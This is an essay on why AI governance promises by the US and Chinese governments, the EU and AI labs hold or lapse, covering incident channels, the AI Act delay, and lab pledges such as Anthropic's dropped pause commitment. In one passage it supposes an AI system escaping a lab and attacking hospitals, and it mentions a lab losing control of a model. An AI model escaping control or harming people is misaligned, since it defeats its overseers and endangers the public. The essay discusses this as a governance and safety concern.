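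BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. The next day, Bessent described the understanding on military decisions.

The two governments had also planned another session of their AI dialogue for the autumn, but it is unclear whether it took place. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese version said "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, published by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. On November 17, EconoTimes'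 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the session as due.

By December 5, neither government appeared to have announced that the promised dialogue had taken place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation there as part of it. Although the promise was small and had a date, it was too vague for an outsider to tell whether the governments had kept it.

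### Constraint, or a promise both sides liked?

Trump reversed much of Biden's AI policy, yet he agreed with Xi on something close to Biden's 2024 statement. Bessent presented the new understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, which suggests that the 2024 statement may not have constrained Trump. If it had, we would expect him or his officials to feel some pressure to honour it, or at least to mention it.

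A February 2026 conference in Spain also counts against that reading. There, 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed principles on military AI that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States had endorsed a similar text in 2024, under Biden, but neither it nor China endorsed this one. The Trump administration evidently did not feel bound to repeat its predecessor's promises about military AI. It made the promise discussed above because it wanted an agreement with Xi.

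The promise also required little change from the American armed forces. A 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed them to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, and a Pentagon directive dating from 2012 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China made a larger concession in 2024, at least formally, because it had not made such a statement before. But nobody outside its government knows whether China cancelled or changed any weapon as a result.

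The 2026 understanding covers more than the 2024 one but sets a lower standard. In 2024, Biden and Xi said that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described the 2026 understanding, in AsiaOne, as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approves a week of drone strikes and lets software choose every target would meet this standard. The word "major" is also open to interpretation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

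Both sides therefore gave up little by making the promise, which probably explains its survival better than any penalty does. The gain from a breach, $G$, could rise if one side developed weapons that won battles by acting faster than a human can follow. Air defence commanders already face some of this pressure, because they may have only seconds to respond to a missile.

Washington would not trade away its controls on AI chips. The Commerce Department tightened them for China three days before the leaders met, and Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition. Keeping the understanding separate from that competition protects the promise from disputes over chips, but it also means that neither government has put anything it values at risk. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent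 on AI race with China* (2026).

A promise that is easy to abandon can still be useful if its purpose is to prevent mistakes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it has survived every change of leader on both sides because neither country gains from being unable to call the other. The AI incident channel could last for the same reason. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked American hospitals, both governments would want the United States to know quickly that the Chinese government had not ordered the attack.

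A channel helps only if governments are willing to use it, though. China cut off several kinds of military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI channel is also weak because a government that hides an embarrassing incident may never be found out. EconoTimes reports that governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Naming an office, defining which incidents count and sending regular test messages would at least make silence easier to notice.

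Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, officials who meet often about tariffs may find it easy to add AI to the agenda, but a breakdown over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue too. The current trade truce expires in January 2027.

The United States has made more substantial AI arrangements with friendly governments, but these aim to secure supply rather than restrain AI development. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, an earlier American-led group of this kind, as a coalition based on economic exchange rather than shared democratic values. Partners that receive chips and investment have good reason to resist an American exit, so these groups may develop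 the coalition lock-in that the safety declarations lack. They would help with safety only if members later made access to chips conditional on following safety rules.

### A binding law that changed before it applied

The European Union's AI Act is much harder to drop than a declaration. It is law in all 27 member states, and changing it normally takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member governments. The Act's strictest duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to start on August 2, 2026.

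The duties did not start on time because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline. It postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ursula von der Leyen headed the Commission both when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in November 2025, so a change of leader cannot explain the delay. The 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right, but Chatham House puts more weight on pressure from industry, fear of American retaliation and anxiety about economic growth. In the terms used earlier, $G$ had risen. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were also running late, which was a practical reason for the delay.

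The timing probably made the delay easier. A company that has already paid to comply may want its rivals to pay too, but many European companies had not yet spent the money in July 2026, and dozens of their chief executives had asked for a pause the year before. Biden's chip rule was also dropped shortly before companies had to comply. Rules seem most vulnerable between adoption and the compliance date, when businesses expect the cost and nobody yet earns anything from the rule. Legislators could shorten this period, or start with a duty that companies can meet quickly and add the expensive ones later.

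Legal force still made a difference. Trump ended Biden's order with a signature, while the European delay took about eight months of public negotiation. If the negotiators had failed to agree by August 2, the original duties would have applied, so opponents of the law needed a majority to change it, while its supporters only had to block a deal. The retreat was also partial. The amendment set new dates and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. It left in place the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk than rules about recruitment software do.

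This gives other governments mixed evidence about reliability. A rival that had held back its own AI industry because of the Act's timetable would have seen the timetable lawfully postponed with less than a week to go. An international agreement could guard against this by requiring members to consult one another before delaying the domestic laws that implement it.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first national American elections since Trump revoked Biden's AI order and refused to sign the summit statement in Paris. They were voters' first good opportunity to impose an audience cost for either decision.

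Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates from both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). These are domestic complaints, which a voter could have without knowing that the United States had ever made a promise about AI to another country, let alone broken one.

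Trump's party did badly in the election, but his treatment of Biden's AI commitments is very unlikely to have been the reason. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, concludes that AI does not seem to have swung votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The election may matter more for future commitments than for past ones. Transformer found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well, so politicians who support regulation now have less reason to fear the industry's money. Concern about AI also crosses party lines, unlike concern about the climate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, though the White House had supported limits on state rules. If both parties need the votes of people who worry about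 AI, an AI law is more likely to survive the next change of president than the Paris Agreement was.

Strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer, but Trump could still veto it. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas don't need the president's signature, so the new majority could start using them in January to find out what labs and agencies have done, which would raise the chance of detecting a broken promise.

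The voters' concerns fit some commitments better than others. A law that protected children from chatbots would have obvious defenders in every district. Supporters of a training cap negotiated with China would have to explain how it helps a family worried about its electricity bill, and opponents could say it helps China instead. Supporters might do better to base the cap on domestic rules that voters already want, then ask other countries to match those rules.

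### Before a crisis or after it

Chatham House argues that a substantive and durable system for governing AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly politically worse than coordinating. It says the United States, one of the two leading powers, hosts most of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to limit them through a treaty when it could regulate them itself. China, the other, cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' confidential weights. The report adds that other governments worry more about access to the technology than about strict rules, and that international organisations lack the power or technical skill to impose such rules.

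It also points to the gap between public and private resources. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. Regulators can rarely hire enough experts, or test models without the developers' cooperation, so they struggle to establish the facts an agreement would depend on. Chatham House adds that declining trust in media, governments and scientific institutions makes it harder for countries to agree on what the risks are.

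Chatham House says that rivalry has brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill, but the United States and China have since begun a dialogue. It also calls AI a peripheral concern for decision-makers, which is hard to argue after the midterms, though it did expect attention to grow. Its main claim has held up better. It thought the two powers would refuse inspections, limits on development and penalties, and the 2026 agreements contain none of these.

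Waiting for a crisis is risky because it may not push governments towards restraint. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A much worse attack could strengthen that argument. A crisis might also come when one country is close to a decisive lead and so has the most to gain by refusing a deal. Some AI accidents might leave nobody able to negotiate.

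The response to Chernobyl suggests that voluntary preparation can help governments agree on binding rules quickly after a crisis. When the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could have effects across borders, and the Soviet Union signed it immediately. Negotiators could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before. Governments had shown little interest in making those guidelines binding until the accident.

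The AI incident channel is at an earlier stage than those guidelines were. Washington and Beijing have not published a definition of a serious incident, and no international agency has a draft ready. Swedish monitors could detect Soviet radiation from more than a thousand kilometres away, but no comparable instrument would reveal that a lab had lost control of a model. Governments could start work on definitions and monitoring now, since neither requires them to accept limits on their own AI and both would be very hard to develop during an emergency.

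## What happened to AI labs' commitments

The labs made promises before any crisis, and in more detail than most governments have. But voters can't remove a lab's chief executive, so any penalty for breaking a promise has to come from the lab's staff, customers, investors, regulators or rivals.

### Who can punish a lab

Staff have the most immediate power, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board existed partly to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, so the employees used their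 power against the people meant to hold the company to its promises.

Staff can also reveal a breach that outsiders would miss. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got close to that much. One of its two leaders, Jan Leike, resigned that month and joined Anthropic. OpenAI's breach was defection, since the company never announced that it was dropping the promise.

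Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks recruitment spreads good practice too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company. It also suggests a weakness in relying on recruitment. If every lab drops a promise, none of them loses recruits over it, because applicants have no lab to join that kept it.

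Customers can switch to another lab quickly, but few can tell whether a lab has kept its safety promises. Investors can sell their shares or refuse to buy them, but many safety promises limit profits, so some investors may welcome a lab's decision to drop one. Governments have much stronger options than criticism, such as restricting a lab's models. In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

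When a lab breaks a promise, rivals can hire its disappointed staff, but they can also respond by breaking their own promises. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every lab a reason to loosen its commitments further.

### What the labs promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies intended to follow the commitments until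 regulations on the same issues took effect. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) notes that the administration meant to pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress had passed no such law by the time Biden left office.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but he could not revoke these promises because the companies had made them. However, the officials who had received the promises were gone, and their successors had little reason to ask about them.

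*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examines whether the 16 companies kept their eight commitments. The team divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Two researchers independently scored every company 1 or 0 on each indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

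OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. The average was a little over half. These are some of the indicators:

| What the researchers looked for | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Reports which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
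| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Tests for every type of risk named in the commitment | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its model could do, which is also good advertising. Far fewer published evidence of measures that cost money or give outsiders access. Protection of model weights was the worst of the eight commitments, with 11 companies scoring zero. (The paper gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies imply 17.)

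A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence. Some companies may have kept promises without saying so, and secrecy about security can be sensible. Other scores are too high, because companies that make no images or audio got credit for labelling AI-generated images and audio.

The study cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. The seven original signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. As with treaties, companies may be more willing to sign when they have less to change.

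The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds above which its models' risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Anthropic was therefore not the only company that had promised to stop, although each company chose its own thresholds.

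By December 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signatories. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived. Governments had also promised thresholds at Seoul but produced none. The companies' promise was easier to check because each had to publish its own document by a fixed date. Even so, ten months after the deadline, METR had counted no framework from the other eight signatories, and they had faced no visible penalty.

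### What they took back

In February 2025 Google deleted the part of its AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. The list dated from the 2018 employee protest over Maven. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. Some employees objected, but there was no revolt like the one in 2018. Shares in Google's parent company fell by about 7 percent the next day, much more likely because it had just reported disappointing cloud sales and a large increase in spending than because of the deletion.

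Other labs had moved the same way. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quoted the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark on companies that had once broadly prohibited military work: "Boy oh boy has that changed."

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause resembles a treaty's escape clause, but OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold. If two labs had such clauses, each could cite the other's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

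Anthropic made the most prominent retreat. GovAI explains that under its original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with more flexible responses. Semafor reported that a board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Tying oneself to the mast is almost exactly what political scientists mean by "tying hands". According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

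Anthropic announced the change openly, and its policy had always been voluntary, so this was exit rather than defection. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders still thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. If that view spreads, other labs bear part of the penalty, because their promises become less believable even though they had no part in the change.

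Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety". But she had objected to its policy from the start because she thought it paid too little attention to the harm that existing AI systems cause, so Anthropic lost little support from her by changing it.

All three labs cited competition to justify their decisions, and their promises failed when $G$ rose. None had changed its chief executive since making the original promise, so the problem of inherited commitments, which causes so much trouble between governments, has hardly arisen at the leading labs yet.

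### The bill for dropping the pause pledge

Anthropic is the best lab to examine for an audience cost, because it made safety part of its public identity. A large public reaction came on November 18, 2026, nine months after it dropped the pledge and the day before its shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a coalition called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic had published a post explaining the change. The signatories included three Fields medallists and the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

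The next day, Anthropic raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest share offering in history, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks runs the organisation behind the statement, so he had no reason to play down its effect. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, 17 percent above its valuation at the offering price. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

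Anthropic's value had slipped towards $1 trillion by November 28. Attributing the fall to the statement would require further evidence, because investors already knew about the statement when they bid the price up on the first day. They had also read the company's own warning in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Even the signatures are a poor measure of anger about the pledge. The statement mainly accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it. Some signatories want AI built as fast as possible, and they are unlikely to have minded losing the promise to pause. In the terms used for voters, much of the anger is a policy effect, a reaction to what Anthropic is doing rather than to its dropping the pledge.

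The same is true of the most visible staff protest, which was against the AI race itself. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that his announcement drew 159 million views. Within days, the chief executives of several labs were calling for slower development, so Coxon may have changed more than the 1,000 signatures did.

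Anthropic replied by pointing to its safety tests and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described as setting out when to slow development. The company had removed the pause pledge from that policy seven months earlier, so it was evidently still getting some reputational benefit from a promise it had weakened.

The largest penalty may be the loss of allies. Nolan reports that prominent AI safety researchers who once sympathised with Anthropic now see it as a threat. Many of its early employees came from this group, whose approval also made its claims more believable to others. Losing their support could hurt recruitment over several years, but a company with more than 5,000 staff and $81 billion in new funding can find other recruits.

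### A limit Anthropic kept

In the same week that it dropped the pause pledge, Anthropic kept a different commitment at a cost to its business. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic challenged this in court.

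The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, but the supply-chain label could have cost the company far more. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Members of the public also reacted, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

Differences between the two commitments may explain why Anthropic kept its military limits but not its commitment to pause. A pause hurts a company more the faster its rivals advance, and the company cannot know beforehand how long the pause will last. The military limits put specific business at risk. They also concerned uses that anyone can picture, whereas the public could not easily tell whether Anthropic's protections were adequate for its next model. Customers who admired the company's refusal to drop the limits could reward it the same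 day by downloading its app.

Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the view that labs will abandon any promise once it becomes inconvenient. But it does not prove that Anthropic feared an audience cost. Its leaders may have refused because they thought the uses were wrong, in which case $V$ was high and they needed no threat of punishment.

In November 2026 Amodei disclosed another costly act of restraint by Anthropic, which had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had not promised the delay in advance, so it is closer to a sunk cost than to tying hands, and outsiders cannot easily check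 how much it set the company back.

### When other companies miss their targets

Companies in other industries have been making public pledges for much longer than AI labs have. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Eighty-eight missed their targets. Another 320 stopped reporting on theirs, so the public never learned whether they met them.

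Only three of the 88 failures received media coverage. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders after a failure. Yet companies had received better media coverage and better ratings after announcing their targets.

AI labs attract more scrutiny than most of these firms. Newspapers reported Anthropic's policy change at once, so the chance of detection, $d$, is higher for a formal change of policy than it was for a missed emissions target. It may be much lower when a lab neglects internal work, such as providing the computing power OpenAI promised. Labs' promises are also vaguer than emissions targets, which have a number and a date. For example, Wang and colleagues struggled to decide what would count as success in "empowering trust and safety teams".

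A lab could promise to publish a report on each of its commitments every six months. Anyone could then see a missing report and recognize it as a breach, so the lab could at least not stop reporting unnoticed. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar transparency report six months after companies make a commitment.

### Laws that hold a lab to its own policy

Since January 2026, California's SB-53 has required large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Enforcement no longer depends on staff or customers getting angry, and the legal duty remains when a company changes its chief executive.

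The fines are tiny compared with the stakes. A million dollars is about a millionth of Anthropic's market value. A lawsuit would also expose internal documents and bring bad publicity, which might matter more, but a lab that expected to win a decisive lead would be unlikely to stop because of the fine or the lawsuit.

SB-53 also lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic replaced its pause pledge while this law was in force. The law therefore deters labs from breaking their commitments but still allows them to withdraw those commitments. Legislators could partly close this gap with a rule borrowed from treaties, requiring a lab to give, say, six months' notice before it weakens a safeguard. They could also write the most important safeguards into the law itself.

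Consumer protection law offers a second route, because a regulator can turn a company's promises into an order that is expensive to break. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook paid nothing at first, but it agreed to a 20-year order that forbade further deception. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue.

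CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, as part of an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. Rules against deception work best against a lab that claims to run tests it has skipped, and are much less useful against one that announces a weaker policy and then follows it. They may also encourage lawyers to make promises vaguer, because a vague claim is harder to prove false. This protection may also depend on who is in office, since a new government can change the regulator's priorities.

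### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic has tried to protect its mission through its ownership structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's filing, a single share held by a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost all other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to abandon a costly safety policy by replacing its board.

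They cannot punish it for abandoning one, either. The arrangement protects the founders' judgement, which led Anthropic to drop the pause pledge in February 2026, when the trust already existed. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, criticises the trust and the board as weak and open to investors' influence. The founders' share reduces investors' voting power, but the company may still need their money.

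The structure should help more when the chief executive changes. The trust could choose directors who would insist that the new chief executive keep an existing policy, and the founders could use their vote to support those directors. But the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and the company can amend the trust's powers. The structure also doesn't commit a future board to any particular safety rule. A stronger version might require the company to get the trustees' consent before weakening one.

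### Binding every lab at once

If competition is the main reason labs drop their promises, a rule that binds all of them should last longer than separate pledges. Employees made this case before most of their bosses did. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 people at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted labs to be able to slow down together, but the letter did not oblige any company to do so.

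In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress, and the heads of several rival companies expressed support. President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies instead signed a voluntary accord. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of each board (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

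The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no verification mechanism, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require labs to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give evaluators working inside the company access similar to an employee's. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could stop a lab from training or releasing a dangerous model. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei writes (quoted in VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman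 called for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed humans', and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

Anthropic has adopted its own experimental waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a lab will accept when its rivals must accept it too. A lab that is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival may lose its lead if it alone waits 75 days, but it will probably keep that lead if every lab waits that long.

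That calculation also explains why critics suspect the labs' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to benefit itself at its competitors' expense. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but small developers cannot. If an audit cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

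Exempting companies with less revenue would partly solve the problem of cost. California applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a federal law could do the same. A waiting period would also mostly restrict labs at the frontier. But an exemption based on revenue could let a small company release a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify.

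The labs' self-interest could make the rules last, as DuPont's did for the limits on CFCs. Labs that had paid for auditors and accepted a waiting period would not want competitors to avoid the same requirements, at least until one lab believed it could pull far ahead. Their self-interest would be worrying, though, if they were writing the rules alone.

The labs might also defend a weak law because it displaced stronger ones. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should primarily be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. By early December, Congress had passed neither version.
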